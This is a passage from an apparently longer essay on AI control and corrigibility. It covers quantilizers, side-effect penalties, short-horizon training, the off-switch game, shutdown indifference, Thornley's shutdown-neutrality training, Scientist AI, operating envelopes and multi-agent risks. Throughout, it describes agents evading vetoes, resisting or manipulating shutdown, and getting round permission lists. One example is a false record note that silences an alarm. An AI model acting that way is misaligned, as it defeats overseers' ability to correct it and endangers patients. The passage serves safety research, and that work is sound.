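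The bound also assumes that whatever the score leaves out is mostly harm. If it includes large benefits too, the nurses' average could look harmless because some nurses' unscored kindnesses offset other nurses' unscored mistakes. Selecting by score might then keep the mistakes and lose the kindnesses. Carey shows that the guarantee disappears if the unscored benefits have no upper limit. The bound also doesn't cover actions that are safe only when a person takes them. A nurse can silence an alarm while sitting beside the bed, but an agent that copied her would leave the patient unattended with the alarm off.

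Long tasks weaken the bound further. An agent that applied *q* = 0.01 separately to three decisions in a row could make a harmful sequence a million times as likely as it was when people made the decisions. To keep the factor at 100, the agent would have to choose among whole plans, but the hospital may have few examples of complete plans.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions are supposed to come from. There is no record of skilled humans controlling a swarm of a thousand drones. A language model could supply the plans instead, since drawing 100 from it and keeping the best also makes any plan at most 100 times as likely. But if unsanctioned plans were anywhere near as common as the 3% rate of unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute recorded for GPT-5.6 Sol, that limit would guarantee nothing, because 100 times 3% is more than 100%. The safety comes from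 the trusted distribution, and random choice adds little by itself. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes quantilization among the retargetable decision rules to which his power-seeking results apply.

Carey tested quantilizers on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a deliberately poor scoring rule. The hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, which a maximiser achieved by falling over. Quantilizers outperformed the maximisers in all three. However, plain imitation of the human players did somewhat better than quantilizing in two of them, and only the strictest quantilizer, with *q* = 0.01, clearly beat imitation in the third. *When to use quantilization* notes that, for a given limit on how far an agent may depart from the trusted distribution, no other method earns a higher score. In *An Approach to Technical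 AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind nevertheless expects such conservative methods to lose too much performance to be worthwhile.

### Penalising side effects

Attainable utility preservation, the subject of *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), leaves the agent free to maximise but subtracts points for large changes in what it could do next. Designers choose a set of auxiliary objectives that have nothing to do with the task. For each one, the agent estimates *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), the total it could still earn on objective *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and compares this with doing nothing, *a*₀. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the formula:

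PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|

The agent then maximises its ordinary reward minus *w* × PENALTY/SCALE, where *w* sets how cautious the agent is and SCALE keeps the units comparable. The penalty counts gains in ability as much as losses, so an agent that acquired passwords would be penalised even if it never used them.

The earlier drone earned 10 points per target, faced a veto on 30% of its attacks, and could destroy the communication tower using time and ammunition worth 1 point. Suppose destroying the tower changes the drone's auxiliary scores by 6, each strike on a target changes them by 4, and SCALE is 1. If *w* is too low, the drone destroys the tower, and if *w* is above 2.5, the penalty for a strike exceeds the 10 points it earns, so the drone does nothing.

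| Targets in the mission | Values of *w* at which the drone strikes targets and leaves the tower alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 to 2.5 |
| 20 | 1.97 to 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.37 to 2.5 |

The workable range of *w* narrows because a longer mission makes the escape more worthwhile. On a long mission, designers would have to set *w* almost exactly right using uncertain estimates of *Q*.

Comparing an action with doing nothing causes a further problem in medicine. A patient with sepsis may die without treatment, so successful treatment makes a large difference. If any auxiliary objective depends on the patient's condition, the agent is penalized for that difference as a side effect. Comparing the action with standard care would make more sense, but somebody would have to specify standard care for each patient.

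*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* sets the weight by adjusting it while the system runs, and it allows measures other than attainable utility. The method guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It suits insulin dosing fairly well, since dangerously low blood sugar shows up within hours, but it suits mammogram reading less well because a missed cancer may take two years to appear. Limiting the rate is also inadequate when even one undesirable outcome, such as a destroyed tower, would be unacceptable.

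### Objectives with an early end

An AI agent's objective can be written to reward only what happens during its task. If an insulin agent earns a point for each hour the patient's blood glucose stays in range until its eight-hour shift ends, being in charge next month would earn it no points. David Dalrymple proposed objectives of this kind in 2022, so that an agent would prefer to shut down after a set period.

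The agent can still have an incentive to delay calling a nurse during the shift. If a call ends its control, it loses up to seven points by calling after one hour and almost none by calling in the last minutes, so the incentive to delay is strongest at the start of the night. Cutting the horizon to one hour would remove most of that incentive, but insulin keeps working for several hours, and an agent that ignored everything after the first hour would have no reason to prevent dangerously low blood sugar at 3 a.m. The horizon has to be about as long as the effects of the agent's actions, which can leave the agent plenty of time to evade oversight.

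*MONA* (2025) describes a training method that relies on an overseer for foresight. For each action, the agent receives an immediate reward plus an approval score, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improved future prospects. Training optimises each action only for that sum, so later rewards never count in favour of an earlier action. For example, a diabetes specialist could score down a large evening insulin dose because it would cause low blood sugar overnight. But if the agent withheld an alarm and collected rewards for the next six hours, those rewards would not reinforce the decision to withhold it.

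*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* favours this method over weaker optimisation and reports that it worked on language models. In one test, a model wrote checks for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training can reward the model for writing easy checks that its program will then pass. When trained with the short horizon and approval, the model did not learn this two-step strategy.

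An agent trained with the method in *MONA* can still cheat within a single step, which the paper describes as easier to deal with. An insulin agent could learn to attach a persuasive note to a poor dose, because approval comes immediately. The method also depends on the overseer's foresight, since a good plan that the specialist can't recognise as good earns little approval. That is a drawback for armies, which are interested in AI planners partly because they hope for plans that no officer would have thought of.

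### Deferring because the operator knows more

A system might accept a veto because it treats the veto as information about what a person values. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a robot that tries to maximise what a person values but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) sets the value of switching off at zero. If *U* is the action's value to the person, acting at once is worth E[*U*] on average. Asking a person who always decides correctly is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than E[*U*] because the person stops only the actions with a negative value and stops all of them.

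Say a drone has found a convoy. Striking it is worth 10 points if the convoy is military and −20 if it carries refugees.

| Chance that the convoy is military | Strike at once | Ask an operator who is always right | Ask an operator who refuses 5% of good strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 6.65 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.55 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.41 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.50 |

When the drone is 70% confident, asking a perfect operator is worth 6 points more than striking without asking, but at 99% it is worth only 0.2 points more. With the slightly unreliable operator, the drone does better by striking without asking once it is more than about 97.6% sure. The drone therefore has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain. Military developers work hard to make target recognition more confident, but that confidence may be wrong, for instance because the drone has never seen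 refugees travelling in old army lorries.

*Corrigibility* objects more fundamentally that uncertainty about the objective protects only against mistakes the designers allowed for. It imagines a system that must maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. The system would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It could learn something from their protests about their present satisfaction, but not that satisfaction was the wrong aim. A hospital would face the same problem if it gave an agent the wrong objective.

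*Revisiting the shutdown problem* is more optimistic. It compares the agent to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when its owner asks. An urgent request to stop is strong evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's preferences also has a reason to comply simply because they want it to. The argument is persuasive for agents that have learned to care about those preferences. The paper also acknowledges *Off-switching not guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth's 2025 challenge to the off-switch result.

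### Making shutdown worth the same

Another approach is to make the agent indifferent to being stopped. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system if it turns against people. A capable system would try to take control of the guard or the explosives, but it would have no reason to if it were indifferent to the explosion.

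As the drone calculation showed, an agent gains by evading a veto that earns it too little and by provoking one that earns it too much. Soares and colleagues prove the same for a shutdown button in general, and suggest setting the two values equal. A correcting term can keep them equal whatever the agent does:

- If nobody presses the button, the agent earns its normal score, *U*ₙ.
- If somebody does, it earns a shutdown score, *U*ₛ, plus a correction *f*(*a*).
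- *f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | not pressed, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | pressed, *a*]

Here *a* is the agent's earlier action. The correction is larger for a valuable target than for a minor one, so the drone no longer gains by escaping a veto on the most valuable sites. Its expected total for any action is now E[*U*ₙ | not pressed, *a*], and it behaves as if nobody would press the button.

Ignoring the possibility of a stop command creates new faults. A drone that does this has no reason to repair a broken receiver, or to make sure that smaller drones it launches obey the command too. Soares and colleagues require an agent to pass on its shutdown behaviour to any agents it builds.

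A drone that is indifferent to whether the button is pressed can also gain by influencing when people press it. Suppose a mission is worth 10 points in clear weather and 2 in fog, and each is equally likely. If the operator's decision to stop the mission doesn't depend on the weather, the drone expects 6 points. If the drone could frighten the operator into stopping it whenever there was fog, every mission that went ahead would be worth 10, and the correction would raise the value of stopped missions to 10 as well. The drone would then expect 10 points instead of 6, so it would give up as much as 4 points to arrange this.

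Soares and colleagues listed five requirements, including full effort on the task when nobody intervenes, and knew of no solution that met them all. The idea has also rarely been tried on working systems. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that most proposals for getting agents to accept shutdown are hard to implement with machine learning or hard to test on today's agents.

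### No preference about how long to run

Cullen and colleagues did test a proposal from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. He had proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers the outcome of carrying on and try to cause it if it prefers the outcome of stopping. Theorems of this kind assume, among other things, that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes, so Thornley proposes training agents that can't rank some pairs.

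Someone can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. Someone who thinks a surgeon's pay and a dentist's pay are equally good will take whichever job adds £100. Someone who can't rank life as a surgeon against life as a soldier probably won't be swayed by £100 either way. Thornley wants an agent to lack a preference in this second way between runs of different lengths, but to have preferences between runs of the same length. Given some further conditions, such an agent never gives anything up to make an earlier or later shutdown more likely. It still tries to do the task well in whatever time it has.

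Cullen and colleagues define a lack of preference by behaviour. The agent has to choose at random between a short and a long run, and then reliably do its best in the run it has chosen. To train this, they put an agent through the same situation many times with the reward:

*r* = λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *c*/*m* is the agent's score as a share of the best possible for the length it chose, *i* is the number of the current run, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen that length. λ is a constant below 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long run twice would earn 0.9 for a perfect score on a third long run and 1.11 for a perfect score on a short one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate, and its best strategy is to choose at random.

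Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried the method on simple agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. Cullen and colleagues extended it to neural networks that collect coins on small grids, where stepping on a button delays shutdown. On grids they had not seen before, networks trained with the method collected 11% to 17% more of the coins available for their chosen run length than conventionally trained networks did.

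They also fine-tuned language models, and reran those experiments in October 2026 after finding that their earlier results were partly due to the order of the options. The update, *Towards shutdownable agents*, covers four fairly small models: Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b. In this test, always choosing the same length scores 0 and choosing by a fair coin flip scores about 0.9. The models averaged between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with 0.06 or less after conventional training. The models still picked the better piece of work for the chosen length almost every time.

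A harder test was whether this lack of preference would carry over to choices about the risk of shutdown. In one problem, a model summarising a legal case has a 65% chance of being shut down early, in which case its summary would score 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, in which case it would score 9. The model can spend time on a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25% but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent maximising expected score would write it. A neutral agent would not, because the script lowers the score whether shutdown comes early or late.

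| Model | Paid to influence shutdown after conventional training | After Thornley's training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% |

All four models moved in the intended direction but still paid to influence shutdown in about two-thirds or more of their answers. The effect was larger, at 17 to 27 percentage points, when influencing shutdown would bring only a small gain. Added randomness doesn't seem to explain the shift, because the models still chose sensibly in most control questions, and two of them fell below 50% on the small-gain test, which noise alone would not cause.

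These were multiple-choice questions that openly described the shutdown and the trade-off involved, whereas an agent on a ward would come across a chance to delay an alarm during other work. *ShutdownMod* (2026), on which Thornley also worked, offers a more realistic test. It takes recordings of agents doing ordinary tasks, inserts a request to shut down, and lets the agent check that the request is genuine before deciding whether to stop. Developers could use it to compare an agent before and after training. The agents' stated reasons for carrying on include prioritizing the task, as in the earlier shutdown tests.

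*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that the method reduces performance too much. If the trained agent can collect one coin in a short run or a thousand in a longer one, it still chooses between them at random. Thornley replies that this random choice is for training, where the agent can fix its run length. In real use, every length usually has some chance of happening, so the agent can concentrate on doing well at each of them. This is a good answer to the coin example, but *Towards shutdownable agents* leaves an experimental test of it to future work.

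Even if Thornley is right, the method has a drawback, because an agent must sometimes keep itself running to do its job. An insulin agent should ask for a new battery before the old one fails, and a drone should swerve to avoid gunfire. If training treated a flat battery or a crash as another early shutdown, a neutral agent would use no resources to prevent either. Designers could have separate software handle batteries and evasive manoeuvres, or try to train the agent to distinguish an operator's command from an accident. The second option would bring back some of the preference for staying on that the method removes.

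### Answering questions without pursuing outcomes

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes avoiding the problem by building a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without trying to bring anything about. Its training objective would not depend on its interactions with the world.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the design. A Predictor receives a question *y* and a context *x*, and returns an estimate, *Q*(*y* | *x*), of how probable *y* is given the data and a starting set of beliefs. A separate layer then releases the estimate, withholds it, or first checks it against a guardrail. The Predictor can also supervise an agent. For example, before an insulin agent gave 20 units, the Predictor could estimate the probability of dangerously low blood sugar overnight, and the guardrail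 could block the dose if the estimate exceeded 5%.

The Predictor's training never rewards it for what happens after it answers, so it gains nothing if the dose goes ahead or if it remains in use. *AI Safety* (2026) calls this consequence-invariant training. Without it, even a system that only makes forecasts could learn to influence events. For example, an army might mobilise whenever a forecast puts the risk of attack above 50%, and mobilising might provoke its neighbour into attacking. A forecast of 95% would then bring about the attack it predicted. A forecast of 10% could also prove accurate, because the army would not mobilise. If training rewarded forecasts for proving accurate, it could favour 95%, because an attack after mobilisation would be almost certain, while peace without mobilisation would be less so.

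*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) examines forecasts like these, which can have several self-consistent answers. It places the difficulty in the layer that decides what to release, since the Predictor can treat an announcement as another given condition and estimate what would follow. It also suggests letting a guardrail use a range of probabilities. If the risk from a dose were between 2% and 9%, a guardrail with a 5% limit would use the upper figure and refer the case to a doctor.

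The main weakness of Scientist AI is that it only makes predictions, while hospitals and armies need tasks carried out. A Predictor can estimate the effects of 20 units of insulin, but something else has to choose the dose and give it. If engineers connect the Predictor to a program that uses its predictions to select the plan most likely to win a battle from 1,000 options and then carries it out, the combination is an agent, and the argument about instrumental goals applies again. When the Predictor is used as a guardrail, it leaves the supervised agent's aims unchanged and depends on someone asking about the right harm. For example, a question about low glucose would not reveal that the agent was also delaying an alarm. *AI Safety* therefore presents the Predictor as one part of a larger system that includes independent verification and operational controls.

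The case for the design is still largely theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives two "semi-formal" arguments, one that the predictions would be accurate and one that the released answers would be safe. Both depend on the Predictor being honest, meaning that its probabilities are close to those the evidence supports. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* mentions war and medical treatment as areas where the stakes are high. In both areas, the data that would make a predictor accurate are often scarce or secret.

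### When training teaches something else

All these proposals specify what a system should maximise or estimate, but a trained network can learn a different rule, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. An agent trained to ignore its run length might learn to do so only when the prompt mentions shutdown. The four language models that still usually gave something up to influence shutdown had learned either the intended rule weakly or a narrower one, and their answers are consistent with either.

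*Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about an extreme case of this gap. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training, so its training gives no information about how it will act in unfamiliar situations. In new situations where the agent could continue in many different ways if it stayed on, most of those reward functions would favour avoiding shutdown. The paper argues that real models generalise much better than the theorem assumes. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one either, even though it has never seen one.

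The reply is convincing for ordinary extensions of a familiar rule, but less so for a rule as unusual as having no preference between a long run and a short one, because training on human writing gives a model many examples of people leaving snakes alone and few of people who don't mind when they stop. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that instilling this rule robustly might be as hard as giving an agent the right goals, which would make it a poor safeguard against wrong ones. Thornley expects it to be easier, because trainers can observe the length of a run exactly but can only estimate whether an agent shares their aims.

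Engineers can put some of these mechanisms in ordinary code outside the trained network, where they can read them. The code can draw the random number in a quantilizer, subtract the penalty for side effects, or block a dose when its predicted risk exceeds 5%. But it would still rely on estimates learned in training. If the network put a dose's risk below 5% when it was actually higher, the code would work as written and still allow the dose.

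## Limits on what a system is able and permitted to do

A hospital or an army can also restrict what a system can reach without changing its objective. The drone in the earlier calculation scores more by destroying its operator's communication tower, but it can't do so if its weapons computer rejects the tower as a target. Hospitals similarly give a temporary doctor access to one ward's records but not to the payroll, whatever her motives. The main advantage of restriction is that it doesn't require knowing what the system is pursuing, though someone has to work out in advance which abilities are dangerous.

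### What an operating envelope contains

An operating envelope turns these restrictions into conditions that software can check. The figures below are invented examples for an AI agent that manages insulin on a hospital ward and a drone that hunts radars.

| Limit | Insulin agent | Drone | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of case | Adults with diabetes who are not pregnant | Two types of air-defence radar | The patient's record; a signal classifier |
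| Amount | 4 to 40 units a day, no change above 20% | One strike | Arithmetic; a counter |
| Place | One ward | A rectangle of 6 by 4 km | The ward's network; satellite navigation |
| Duration | 72 hours | 40 minutes | A clock |
| Handing back | Two low readings, or none for 30 minutes | No reliable position, or a possible civilian radar | The glucose sensor; the drone's receivers |

Some of these checks are much more dependable than others. Clock readings are hard to falsify, but an enemy could shift the drone's apparent position by 5 km by sending it false navigation signals. The drone would then attack outside its rectangle while its check showed it inside. The signal classifier may be a trained network that makes mistakes. A patient's record may show no pregnancy because she doesn't know about it yet. Limits on time and quantity therefore give firmer guarantees than limits on the kind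 of patient or target, although doctors and commanders probably care most about the kind.

A system can still choose among the actions its limits allow. An insulin-dosing agent could keep every dose between 4 and 40 units and still pick doses that delay a handover to a nurse.

### Enforcing the envelope

A language model produces only text, which has no effect until other software acts on it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls that software the harness. The harness is therefore a natural place to limit what the system can do.

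The simplest limit is a fixed list of permitted actions, each with its own allowed values. The harness might accept "give dose" with a patient's number and a quantity between 4 and 40, and reject everything else. If the designers forget to list an action, the agent can't take it. This is a safer failure than with a list of forbidden actions, where the agent could take any action the designers forgot.

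Designers can also let a model recommend an action without giving it the authority to carry it out. For example, the model proposes a dose, and a separate program that holds the pump's password decides whether to give it. In UpDoc, a fixed protocol determines the dose, so the conversational part doesn't even propose one. The separation fails if the model can change the program that checks it, for instance because both run on one computer where the model is allowed to write and run code.

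An agent should wait for a person's approval before taking steps that are hard to undo. Suppose a ward agent takes 300 steps a day and a nurse needs 30 seconds to approve each one. Approving every step would take two and a half hours, which a short-staffed ward can't spare. If only 5% of the steps are hard to undo, approving those would take seven and a half minutes. As with the drone's veto, silence has to count as refusal. The approval also has to come through a channel that only people can use, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as consent.

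Permission can also expire automatically, so that the operator has to renew it rather than remember to withdraw it. The system then needs a safe state to fall back on. An insulin pump that stopped after 72 hours could make a patient with type 1 diabetes dangerously ill within a day, so when the agent's permission expires, a nurse should take over or the pump should keep delivering a fixed dose. A drone whose 40 minutes run out above a town also needs somewhere safe to land.

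### An experiment with business software

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested several of these measures together in a system they built for managing clients, tasks and invoices. Their software shows the model only the actions the current user may perform. When a user with restricted rights asked for a new client record, the software showed the model three of the six actions, and the model replied that it couldn't create one.

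Researchers wrote 25 requests, most of them meant to provoke a mistake. Some left out required details, and one asked to change "John's" phone number in a workspace with three clients called John. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, handled each request once with every limit on, then again with three limits off: filtering actions by permission, checking details before execution, and requiring a person's confirmation. The business application's own access controls stayed on throughout.

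| Result | Limits on | Three limits off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Harmful changes to records | 0 | 2 |
| Requests that needed further human input | 8 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Average time for a routine action | 6.0 seconds | 4.5 seconds |

Sohail and Haider put the same work at 81 seconds by hand, which makes the limited system 13.5 times as fast. But they took the 81-second figure from industry benchmarks and did not time anyone.

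Both harmful changes affected the wrong client. The user had permission and the details were valid, so the access controls did not block the changes. With the limits on, the software could list the matching clients and prompt the user to choose one. It did so in three of the four ambiguous cases.

Surprisingly, the model finished more tasks under tighter limits. Differences in the error messages convincingly explain part of this result. With the checks on, a message named the missing fields and the model asked the user for them, whereas with the checks off, the model received only a general failure notice and guessed. The rest of the explanation is less convincing. Every job with several steps failed when the confirmation step was off, but that may mean only that the software didn't work properly without a step its designers had built it around.

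Each request was tried only once, so the results are weak evidence. Even if the limits made no difference, both harmful changes would occur in the unrestricted trials about one time in four. Seeing no harmful changes in 25 trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. Sohail and Haider reply that some of their limits don't need statistical evidence, because code that leaves an action off the list does so every time. This is true of the permission filter if the code and the permissions are correct. But that filter could not have stopped either harmful change, and the check for ambiguous names depends partly on what the model does.

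The problem of the three Johns can also arise in a clinic. A dose can be within range, for an approved drug, on a doctor's authority, and still go to the wrong patient. Hospitals can reduce that risk by making the agent match a barcode on the patient's wristband. An army has no such identifier for a lorry on a road, and if the enemy is jamming the link, the software can't show an officer the possible targets to choose from. The experiment also tested the limits only against mistakes. GPT-4o-mini was carrying out short office requests and had little reason or opportunity to look for a way round its limits, so the result can't show how they would hold against an agent that did.

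### What testers of a command agent would have to show

In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see how much confidence such testing can justify. They found that established methods assume that a system is stable and that its parts behave together much as they did alone. Neither assumption holds for an agent that accumulates memories and exchanges messages with other agents. They conclude that the published record can't support a broad claim about how the whole system will behave, and they propose ten narrower claims.

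| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Bounded mission envelope | Commanders trust the agent only for a stated role and setting |
| Correct path | Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable |
| Executable constraints | Software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they happen |
| Discrimination | Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs |
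| Diagnosis | They can trace the change to its source and judge whether it was warranted |
| Correction | An authorised correction reaches everything that relied on the old information, in time for the mission |
| Composition | Testers establish afresh, for the whole group, what they had shown for single agents |
| Interfaces | They can observe and test what the agents pass to one another |
| Attribution and propagation | They can find where a failure began and how errors spread |
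| Emergence | They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group |

Richard and colleagues borrow their method for the mission envelope from driverless cars. Engineers declare the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself, then test it on scenarios sampled from that range. Testers can cover a declared range, but they couldn't list everything that might happen. The method suits roads better than battlefields, because an enemy would look for conditions that the testers hadn't sampled. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that the space in which commanders operate is contested and hard to specify.

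Executable constraints work well for setting limits on a system's actions, but much less well for defining its mission within those limits. An engineer can write a rule that no request for a strike within 500 metres of a hospital goes forward without an officer's approval, and the harness can enforce it, but nobody can write "follow the commander's intent" as a rule of that kind.

Evaluators often check the steps an agent took by having a second language model grade a record of what the agent did. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised these graders' false-positive rates by up to 90%. They would use such graders for exploration and sorting cases, but not for certification.

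Test results also go out of date as an agent accumulates memories, even if nobody has updated it. One proposed remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the certified system, replay a sample of live inputs to it, and compare its behaviour with that of the agent in service. A large enough difference would reopen the approval, but nobody has established how large it should be. Many of the methods behind the ten claims come from recent preprints, and none has been validated under the conditions of military command. For now, the claims are most useful as questions for a buyer to ask a supplier.

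### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Some systems need less elaborate limits. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries updated a shared list of priorities for AI safety research. Their framework rates a system on autonomy (how independently it acts), generality (how wide a range of tasks it covers) and intelligence (how well it does them). Risk generally rises with each, and a system high on all three is the hardest to control. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one narrow domain. A robotic lawnmower has only autonomy. A future car that drove itself better than any person would have autonomy and intelligence, but so little generality that the risk of it escaping control would be negligible.

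A tumour detector, like AlphaFold, is capable at one narrow task. Letting it clear mammograms without a radiologist gives it more autonomy and makes a missed cancer more harmful, but it still has no way of working against the hospital. A general-purpose clinical agent that reads records, orders tests, messages staff and prescribes drugs would have high autonomy, generality and capability. The hospital could reduce any of these by letting the agent only draft orders, confining it to diabetes, or giving routine scheduling to a weaker model.

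The framework is a guide to loss of control, not to harm in general. A landmine, for example, has no generality and hardly any intelligence, but it can kill people for decades. Generality is also hard to remove. An agent permitted to work only on diabetes still runs on a model that knows about computer networks and persuasion. Developers can train a model to lose particular knowledge, but further training tends to bring it back.

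### One agent or many services

K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that nobody needs a single agent with all three properties. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job with limited resources and time. Together they could cover the tasks people might want from a general agent, and existing services could help develop missing ones. A service that designs a bridge or plans a treatment can be extremely capable without having any goals for what happens after it delivers the plan. People would compare competing plans and decide which to carry out.

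Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had already argued against this kind of arrangement in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool in his sense only supplies answers, while an agent acts. He argued that having a person read and act on each answer is slow, so organisations that remove the person gain an advantage. He also argued that agents become better even at answering questions, because they can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run next and how long to keep computing.

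The market has moved towards Gwern's prediction. General models now do many jobs for which Drexler's picture suggests separate systems, and companies sell those models as agents. But part of Drexler's case survives, because a model with wide abilities can still be given a narrow job. A hospital can get something close to a service by starting a general model afresh for each job, with no memory of the last one and a short list of permitted actions.

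A system can have the advantage Gwern sees in choosing its own data and still operate within set limits. A diagnostic system that can order the next blood test should often do better than one limited to whatever the doctor sends. Ordering a test is an action, but the hospital can restrict the system to a fixed list of tests, cap the cost, and give it no power over treatment.

Jamming is a practical test of Gwern's argument. A drone that has lost its link can't consult a person or another computer, so it has to carry everything it needs. That creates strong pressure for autonomy. But the drones in Ukraine used a narrow tracking program to cope with jamming, and navies that needed to react quickly used Phalanx, which is narrower still. Neither problem required a general system. The demand for general systems is more likely to come from headquarters, where officers combine intelligence, fuel,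 weather and orders, and lose time passing results from one system to another. An army that gave all of this work to one agent might decide faster than its enemy.

Medicine is limited more by staffing than by reaction time, and the World Health Organization projects a shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030. Software that reads mammograms reduces radiologists' workload while remaining a bounded service. But much of a ward's work falls between such services, such as chasing a late result or noticing that two specialists have prescribed conflicting drugs. Adding more services creates more of this work. A hospital without enough nurses to do it will be tempted to buy an agent with access to everything.

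Drexler's model therefore looks sound for reading a scan or intercepting a missile, and Gwern's argument is strongest for coordination. Hospitals can resist the pressure more easily than armies can, because regulators can hold every hospital to the same limits and no enemy gains from the delay.

### When bounded parts join up

Suppose an army uses one AI service to find vehicles in drone video, another to rank them as targets, a third to assign a weapon and a fourth to assess the damage. Each service stays within its limits, and officers carry the results from one to the next. If the army then automates these handovers to save time, the combined system can select and engage targets without a person, which makes it an autonomous weapon system even though nobody set out to build one.

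A group of agents can also fail when each agent works correctly. In an example from Richard and colleagues, three agents separately plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is valid alone, but each assumes different positions for the army's units. Testing the agents one at a time would never reveal the conflict. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which two models each complied with under 3% of malicious requests when attacked alone, while an attacker who combined them succeeded 43% of the time. The attacker was exploiting the combination, so the figure doesn't predict how often an ordinary team of agents would fail. The experiment still shows that a hospital can't certify a group of agents by certifying each one separately, and it supports Richard and colleagues' view that adding or replacing an agent should reopen the approval of the whole group.

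An operator may not control all the agents in a system. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A hospital can test and switch off its own ward agents, but when these deal with a pharmacy's agent and an insurer's, it can set limits only on its own, and the insurer may have built its agent to keep costs down. Allied armies would have the same problem if one country's agent passed targets to another country's drones. The hospital or the army could refuse such connections, but it would lose much of the benefit it wanted from the agents.

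### Actions nobody listed

A list of permitted actions restricts which commands a system can give, but not the effects of those commands. For example, an insulin agent might be allowed to set a dose, request a blood test, message the nurse and write in the patient's record, but have no command for silencing an alarm. It could get nearly the same result by writing in the record that the sensor is faulty and that staff should ignore low readings until 4 a.m. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, agents similarly used internet access meant for downloading tools to attack outsiders.

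Designers can't review every combination of actions in advance. With four possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about 1.1 trillion sequences, before counting different doses and messages. Designers also have to recheck the limits for each more capable model, even if the list of actions stays the same.

Designers can tighten these limits somewhat. The harness can limit the total dose increase as well as each step, so that a run of small increases can't add up to a large one. It can also check the state of the ward as well as the agent's commands, and call a nurse whenever a low reading goes unanswered for ten minutes, whatever the record contains. Designers could also replace free text with a menu of coded messages, which would prevent the agent from writing the false note about the sensor. But the agent would need free text to report something its designers had never expected, such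 as a patient who has been injecting insulin from her own supply.

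## What human control requires of people

If an AI agent that manages insulin gets around its limits by writing in a patient's record that the sensor is faulty, the remaining safeguard is a nurse who doubts the note. Hospitals and armies rely on people to catch harmful actions that neither a system's objective nor its permissions prevent. The nurse can catch the problem only if she has another way to check the patient's glucose, time to use it, and some reason to suspect an agent that is nearly always right.

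A person controls a system if its behaviour depends on what the person decides, and if the person knows enough, early enough, to decide for good reasons. Someone can be part of the process without meeting either condition, for example if they only press a button whenever a light comes on, as a relay could. This is why campaigners and philosophers speak of "meaningful" human control, a phrase the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes broad agreement among researchers that "mere" control is not enough when a system works faster, and on a larger scale, than its supervisors can follow.

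### In, on and out of the loop

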